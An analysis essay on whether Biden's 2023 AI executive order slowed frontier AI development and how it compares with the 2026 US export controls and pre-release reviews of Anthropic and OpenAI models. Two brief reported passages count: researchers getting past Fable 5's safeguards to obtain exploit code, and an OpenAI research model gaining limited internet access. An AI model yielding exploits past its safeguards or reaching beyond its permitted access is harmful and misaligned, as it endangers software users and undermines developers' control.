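Trump revoked the order along with 77 other executive actions on his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it as item (ggg). The reasons given at the start concern diversity programmes, immigration, inflation and climate policy, and AI appears only in the title of the revoked order.

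On 23 January, Trump issued a second order, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that hindered American dominance in AI, or propose doing so.

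Some papers mistakenly credit this second order with the revocation, which is an easy mistake because its opening section states that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". The White House made the same mistake in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), as did Trump in an order on state AI laws that December (Federal Register (2025)). But in March 2025 Trump had told the Speaker of the House that Executive Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110, in a letter printed as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A note in the U.S. Code also attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14148. The two orders were issued so close together that a test of whether training sped up would give the same result with either date.

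The administration also gave its reasons in the fact sheet, calling Biden's order "dangerous" and accusing it of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". It claimed both that the order "would stifle" innovation and that it had already "hampered" it. The White House gave no example of a delayed model or estimate of the cost. By December 2025 Trump was calling the order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The Washington Times (2025) quoted Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who welcomed the revocation because most of AI's problems "require an ability to innovate faster".

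The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but not the legal power to demand them. Executive Order 14148 preserves any authority the law gives a department, and it did not revoke the 2012 order that gave the Commerce Department the Defense Production Act's section 705 power. The national emergency over cyberattacks, which Biden had used for the proposed rule on foreign cloud customers, also stayed in effect, as Trump told the Speaker.

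NIST's voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also remained in effect after the revocation, although the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not cover every frontier developer.

The law firm Fisher Phillips told its clients that AI companies no longer had to report safety test results for large models. It is unclear whether any developer kept sending BIS information voluntarily. BIS does not seem to have been collecting regular updates, so the revocation mainly freed developers from the next survey and from the quarterly reporting system that BIS had proposed.

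### Training runs and test scores

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 per cent confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year (Epoch AI). Epoch AI fitted this single rate to the years before, during and after the order. Growth could still have changed within that period, but Epoch AI does not report a faster rate after January 2025.

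After the revocation, the largest known training runs grew more slowly than fivefold a year. The record size rose by about 9 per cent in the 142 days between the release of xAI's Grok-3 and that of Grok 4, released in July 2025. Fivefold annual growth would have raised it by nearly 90 per cent.

There are better data on what the models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many standard tests into one score. The best model on the index was GPT-4, with 126.2 points, when Biden signed the order, and OpenAI's o1, with 142.7, when Trump revoked it. That is a rise of 13.4 points a year. Over the next twelve months the best score rose by 12.4 points, to 155.1, so by this measure progress was slightly faster under the order than in the year after it.

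The index clearly began rising faster four months before the revocation, too early for the revocation to be the cause. Scores rose by about 6 points a year for ordinary models and have risen by about 14 a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this break more formally. For each of four measures of ability, it fitted eight kinds of curve to past results, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted the results of later models. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration.

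An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the break in the index in April 2024. METR, which tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete, and the analysis also found a 40 per cent acceleration in that measure from October 2024. The order was in force on both dates. But Epoch AI describes its method as designed for a single break, so it could have missed a smaller second one in January 2025.

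The slow stretch began well before Biden signed the order. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no model on the index beat it in the seven months before the signing. The order therefore may not explain why the best score rose by less than 4 points between the signing and the summer of 2024.

### Spending on chips

If the order had been holding back investment, companies might have bought more chips after it was revoked. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. The slowdown began soon after Biden signed the order, but 2023 was exceptional because companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth did not return to its 2023 rate after the revocation. It shows some signs of having slowed further, but they are not statistically significant.

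Nvidia's accounts happen to divide almost exactly at the revocation, because its 2025 fiscal year ended on 26 January 2025. Epoch AI gives these figures for its revenue from data-centre computing products:

| Period | Revenue |
|---|---|
| February 2023 to January 2024 | $38.9 billion |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $102.3 billion |
| February to October 2025 (nine months) | $111.0 billion |

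Nvidia's revenue in the last year of the order was 2.6 times that of the year before. To match that growth the following year, it would have needed $158 billion in the final quarter, more than its revenue from the previous three quarters combined. These figures do not suggest that the revocation did any harm, because percentage growth usually falls as a company gets larger and Nvidia sells to the whole world. But they also show no sign that many customers had been waiting for the revocation before buying.

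### Looking for a comparison

A stronger test would include developers that the order never covered, such as those in China. If the order was slowing American companies, their lead over these developers should have shrunk while it was in force and recovered after it was revoked.

The American lead over Chinese models is weak evidence that training sped up after the revocation, because the result reverses if the dividing line moves by one day. On Epoch AI's index, the best American model was 13.6 points ahead of the best Chinese one on the day the order was signed, 3.0 points ahead on the day it was revoked and 8.6 points ahead a year later. But the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, the same day Trump revoked the order. One day earlier the American lead was 9.6 points, and measured from then it shrank slightly over the following year. Chinese developers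 also started far behind in 2023, when there was more room to catch up, and they had to deal with American limits on chip exports.

Economists often approach this kind of question with an event study, which compares a company's share-price return on the day of some news with the return they would have expected given the overall market. An event study of the revocation would be very weak. American stock markets were closed on 20 January for a public holiday, and the next day the White House announced a huge private investment in AI infrastructure, according to Fisher Phillips, so the first prices after the revocation reflected both pieces of news. Investors had also known for months that Trump had promised to repeal the order.

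The signing in October 2023 would be a somewhat cleaner event for studying share prices, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares. The highest of the earlier estimates of a typical company's reporting cost, $1.7 million a year, is less than 0.0001% of the value of a listed company worth $2 trillion. Share prices could show that investors feared long delays or a licensing law, but the cost of filling in a questionnaire would be too small to detect.

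### How small a delay the data could reveal

When training computation grows fivefold a year, it rises by about 3 per cent in a week and 14 per cent in a month. If the order had delayed every model by a month, then without it developers would have been training models with about 14 per cent more computation on any given date, and researchers would have to detect that difference to find the delay.

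Estimates of training compute are far too rough to show whether growth sped up after the revocation. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which equals almost six months of growth if compute grows fivefold a year.

Averaging over many models would help, because errors partly cancel out. Suppose a researcher compares *n* models from before the revocation with *n* from after it, having allowed for the general trend, and wants the gap to be at least twice its standard error. If the errors are independent and typically a factor of 2.2, the number needed on each side is

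n = 8 × (ln 2.2)² / (t × ln 5)²

where *t* is the delay in years and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Delay to every model | Gap in training computation | Models needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 3% | about 5,200 |
| One month | 14% | about 280 |
| Three months | 50% | about 31 |
| Six months | 124% | about 8 |

In 2024, developers around the world announced roughly two models a month above 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, about 30 came out in the nearly 15 months the order was in force, enough to detect a delay of about three months. Collecting 280 models would take almost 12 years. Even these estimates are optimistic, because the formula ignores real differences between models and some of the 30 came from companies outside the United States. Epoch AI has more precise figures for only a few models.

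The order could also have slowed the growth of training computation instead of delaying each model by a fixed amount. If computation had grown fourfold a year under the order instead of fivefold, developers would have been about two months behind schedule when it was revoked. Fourfold growth is within Epoch AI's confidence interval for growth since 2020, so a change of that size over the order's 15 months could easily go unnoticed.

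The capabilities index is a more precise measure. For 23 January 2025, Epoch AI's trend line gives a score of 142.5, and 90 per cent of new record-setting models should score between 139.2 and 145.7. Half the width of that range equals a little under three months of progress. A one-month delay would lower a score by about 1.2 points, which is less than the uncertainty in o1's score.

The flat trends therefore suggest that the order did not delay developers by half a year, unless something else slowed them by a similar amount just as it ended. But a two-week delay would be indistinguishable from no delay in these data, so evidence about small delays has to come from the legal text and from what BIS actually asked companies to do.

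### What else changed that winter

Even a clear speedup in training after January 2025 would have been hard to attribute to the revocation, because much else was changing at the time. The largest change was reasoning models, which several developers were racing to build by early 2025.

Developers were also getting better chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power a dollar bought barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's new Blackwell chips came to account for most spending. A developer with a constant budget could have trained a much larger model in late 2025 than in early 2024, regardless of any legal reporting requirements.

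DeepSeek's R1 gave American companies another reason to hurry. It scored three points below o1, a gap of about two and a half months if scores rise 14 points a year. If American developers released models faster that spring, fear of competition from DeepSeek explains it at least as well as the end of the order's reporting requirements.

Budgets also grew. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI estimates that this spending grew about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. It attributes the rapid growth of both companies' computing power to their rising revenue and funding.

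The government was adding both restrictions on AI and support for it. On 13 January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which was much closer to a licensing system than anything in Executive Order 14110. The next day, Biden signed a separate order on building AI infrastructure, which stayed in force until Trump revoked it that July.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers. Eighteen close allies would have faced almost no limits, most other countries would have faced caps on how many chips they could buy, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could have bought none. Certain companies from allied countries could have exceeded the caps if they kept 75 per cent of their AI computing power in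 top-tier countries.

It also restricted the weights of the largest closed models, using the same compute threshold as Biden's 2023 order. Companies could not send these weights to the bottom tier. In the rest of the world, only companies based in the top tier could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download.

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Framework on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework*. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would hold back American innovation. Older controls on chip exports to China and some other countries remained in force.

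For almost four months after the revocation, frontier developers no longer had the reporting duty but were preparing for stricter rules on their foreign data centres. Those preparations could have hidden a small speed-up in early 2025. Their end in May, when the rules were no longer expected, could also have caused a speed-up that might be mistaken for an effect of the revocation. The rules mattered less to developers that trained and ran their models in the United States, so their effect was probably modest, but any slowdown from the order that a before-and-after comparison is meant to detect would probably be modest too.

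### Models released in the first weeks

Three well-known American models, Grok-3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, came out within six weeks of the revocation. Their developers could not have trained them in that time, so these releases do not show that the revocation sped up training.

Suppose that Harrow, the fictional developer, had its chips ready and was waiting only for the order to end. It starts a 100-day training run on 21 January 2025 and finishes on 1 May. After some weeks of refining and testing, it releases the model in June or July. Many real runs would take longer. Training times for frontier models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI calculates that developers have an economic reason to continue a run for up to about nine months. A large model released in February 2025 therefore resulted from decisions made in 2024, when the order was in force.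 xAI probably also did almost all of Grok-3's training run while the order was in force.

The revocation could have brought such a model forward only if its developer had finished it and was holding it back, and the test scores do not show the jump that releasing held-back models might have produced. None of the three models beat o1, which OpenAI had released in December. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set the next record ten weeks after the revocation, and its score was almost exactly on the trend line.

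Effects on investment would appear much later. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. One approved on the day of the revocation would open in early 2027, and the first model trained there would come out some months after that. Smaller sites can be built much faster, as xAI showed in Memphis, but a delay in the largest projects would not yet be visible in finished models.

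### Faster progress in 2026

Progress may have sped up again in 2026. By late that year, the best score on the capabilities index had reached 174, according to the educational site Globaia. Epoch AI's trend line, based on data up to September, gave about 168 for mid-November. The comparison is rough because older models' scores shift a little between versions of the index, but a six-point lead would put developers about five months ahead of the trend. However, 174 is just inside the range where Epoch AI expected 90 per cent of new records to fall, so progress may not have sped up again.

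In April 2026, Epoch AI's researchers found that three measures had sped up, and they attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Within a few months, developers had started doing more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and their models had started using more computing power to answer and writing out their reasoning first. The three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics problems, which suit this kind of training because a computer can check the answers. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Ending the reporting requirement would have given developers no particular reason to improve faster in those two subjects than in others, so the pattern fits the researchers' explanation better than it fits the revocation.

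## How the order compares with the federal restrictions of 2026

Launch dates can show a two-week delay that would be too short to appear in trends in training computation. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced two Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. Both companies announced what had happened, so the days can be counted and compared with what the 2023 order required.

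### The June order and its limits

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting holes in software. On 2 June President Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public could wait longer. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their cyber abilities.

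Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government could not veto launches and that developers still decided when to launch.

However, the clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves any power that other laws give to a department. The Commerce Department already had power over exports and used it ten days later.

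### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter directing it to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included people inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

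The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do. The company still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and found that it blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, so some of the disruption to users continued after the controls ended.

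On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). His letter also covered "deemed" exports, the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

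The controls lasted 18 days and kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. The first Mythos 5 users to regain access waited at least 14 days. All this time counts as drag because both models were already in use when the letter arrived.

The 19 days when customers could not use Fable 5 were a substantial part of the model's commercial life. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That was 84 days after it released Fable 5, so customers went without the model for more than a fifth of the time between the two releases.

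### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners, but did not issue a legal directive. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was limiting access at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" and said it had replaced an open launch planned for that day, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

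Officials at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer their questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and Axios reported this the next day in *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July.

The general public therefore waited 13 days, while the companies in the preview did not have to wait. Altman's account suggests that the restrictions caused the whole delay, since OpenAI was otherwise ready to launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also been showing the model to officials for a month before the preview. Those meetings would have delayed the release only if OpenAI could have launched the model sooner.

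### The unpublished August framework

Officials reviewed the finished framework with leading developers at the White House on 4 August, three days after the deadline. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The White House had still not published it on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers.

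Most of what is public comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. They told Axios, for another article titled *Scoop* (2026), that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit their own employees' access.

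Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes a delay more likely. Suppose Harrow, the fictional developer, needs five more weeks to prepare a model for sale. If it submits an early version now, officials can test it for 30 days while Harrow finishes, and the review causes no delay. If Harrow waits until the model is ready, the review could delay the launch by the full 30 days. Since the framework is voluntary, Harrow could also launch sooner if it was willing to risk annoying the government.

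A classified threshold also makes planning harder. Harrow could work out for itself whether the 2023 order covered a planned model, but under the 2026 framework it has to ask officials. The Center for Data Innovation had wanted BIS to base its thresholds on performance. The Trump administration adopted something close to that but did not publish the tests.

### The measures side by side

| | 2023 order | Export controls on Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | August 2026 framework |
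|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty or request | Duty to report | Duty to cut off foreign nationals | Request to limit access | Voluntary review |
| Power to stop a release | None | Yes, for foreign nationals; in practice, for everyone | None in law, but OpenAI complied | None in the June order |
| Waiting time | None required | 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days | Up to 30 days |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | Export-control powers | None cited | Executive Order 14409, which cites no specific statute |
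| Public rules | Order and proposed rule published | Letter to one company | None | Unpublished, with a classified threshold |

The 2023 order was more forceful in one respect, because it required developers to answer questions and Executive Order 14409 does not. But developers could answer those questions while they continued to train and sell models, whereas Anthropic could comply with the export controls only by withdrawing its models.

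The 2026 restrictions also came later in a model's development. Officials intervened when a model was finished or already on sale, whereas in 2023 they wanted developers to tell them about a training run before it started.

### Whether training slowed

In its June actions, the government did not order any company to stop training, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have reported that its training slowed. Fable 5.1 came out 63 days after the controls ended, which does not suggest a long interruption.

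The controls could still have slowed research indirectly, because Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to its strongest models and may have relied on them to write code or run experiments. They kept access to the company's older models, so the loss was probably modest.

Anthropic also promised the government dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and joint research. It might otherwise have used some of those engineers and chips to develop its next model. Anthropic did not say how many people or how much compute it would provide, and some of the work continued collaborations that were already nearly two years old.

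The August framework's limit on employees' access could have a larger effect, because a developer may use an unreleased model to help build its successor. If a new model made Harrow's researchers 10 per cent faster, losing it for 30 days would delay them by about three days. If it made them 50 per cent faster, the delay would be about ten days. These figures assume that employees lose all access, but the reports say only that access would be limited.

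The clearest case of stopped training in 2026 was OpenAI's own decision. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The 11-day pause was nearly as long as the delay to GPT-5.6, and it interrupted work that the government's requests had not affected. It was too short to show up in outside estimates of training computation, so it is known only because OpenAI announced it.

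Anthropic published its objections the day the directive arrived, and Altman complained publicly the day of the preview, although both companies had good reasons not to anger the administration. Their complaints make the absence of reported delays under the 2023 order more informative. If the Commerce Department had held up a finished model for two weeks in 2024, somebody would probably have mentioned it, at least during the campaign to repeal the order. A short delay to an unannounced training run would have been much easier to miss.

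### What the critics and the administration said

*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late June some executives at frontier companies had told Politico they considered the administration's ad hoc oversight more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. They said this at a low point for the industry, while Fable 5 was still offline and GPT-5.6 was restricted, and they wanted formal rules to replace the interventions. But their view is consistent with the timeline, since Biden's reporting rule never took effect and the 2026 measures had already kept two companies' products from customers.

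Adam Thierer's opinion is harder to attribute to self-interest or party loyalty, because he had testified against the 2023 order. In June he told Politico that the government's vetting of models was "not voluntary at all". His employer, the R Street Institute, reprinted the remarks as *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). By August he was predicting that the administration would produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach (quoted in Nolan).

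The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made the fullest case that the measures amounted to licensing. It argued that the government now set the standards for new models, chose who got early access and decided when the public could use them. It described Biden's requirements as small in comparison. It also argued that OpenAI's agreement was voluntary only in name, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

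That inference is plausible, though there is no public evidence that an official threatened OpenAI with export controls. The think tank's claim that the controls were a "stark contradiction" of the June order is weaker. They contradicted the order's spirit, but section 3(c) did not affect the Commerce Department's export powers.

The administration denied that it was licensing anything. "No such permission is required or granted," a White House official told Axios, adding that release decisions were entirely up to the companies. The official also said the June order barred mandatory licensing, but the clause only says that the order does not authorise it. The denial is legally correct about GPT-5.6, which OpenAI could have launched on 26 June without permission. But OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government, according to Fortune (2026), so it had evidently been waiting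 for one.

The denial does not hold for Fable 5, because Lutnick's letter announced that a licence was "no longer required", which means that one had been. Administration figures instead defended those controls as a temporary response to a security problem. David Sacks, whom InfoQ (2026) identified as a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible. The model returned to general release within three weeks.

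Much of the disagreement was about procedure. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review. Either proposal would give officials far more power over releases than the 2023 order did, but developers would know the rules beforehand.

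### Whether the 2023 order set a precedent

One could read these events as the outcome that critics of the 2023 order predicted. Biden established that developers of powerful models owed the government information about them, and his successor later decided when developers could sell those models. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Executive Order 14409 resemble those in Executive Order 14110.

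The renamed AI Safety Institute examined both GPT-5.6 and Fable 5's safeguards. Its experience from 2024, under the Biden administration, may have helped the government test the models faster in June 2026 and so shortened the delays, though that earlier work was separate from the order's reporting duties.

The power to hold models back came from American export controls, which rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress passed that law five years before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and BIS could have sent Anthropic the same letter without the order. BIS did not need the order's reports either, because the information that prompted the directive came from Amazon's researchers.

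The administration did not need its own order to restrict models. On 22 May, before Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Fortune (2026) described the government as already running "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for Mythos. An article in Just Security, written before the export controls, argued that the courts would quickly stop any mandatory permit system without a plausible basis in statute, and that the order invoked none. That helps explain why the only measure that legally compelled a developer to withdraw a model used export law.

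If the Biden administration set a precedent for the June 2026 controls, it was more likely the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule than Executive Order 14110. That rule used export-control law to restrict the weights of the largest closed models. The 2026 controls went further in one respect, by restricting foreign nationals' use of a model that stayed on American servers.
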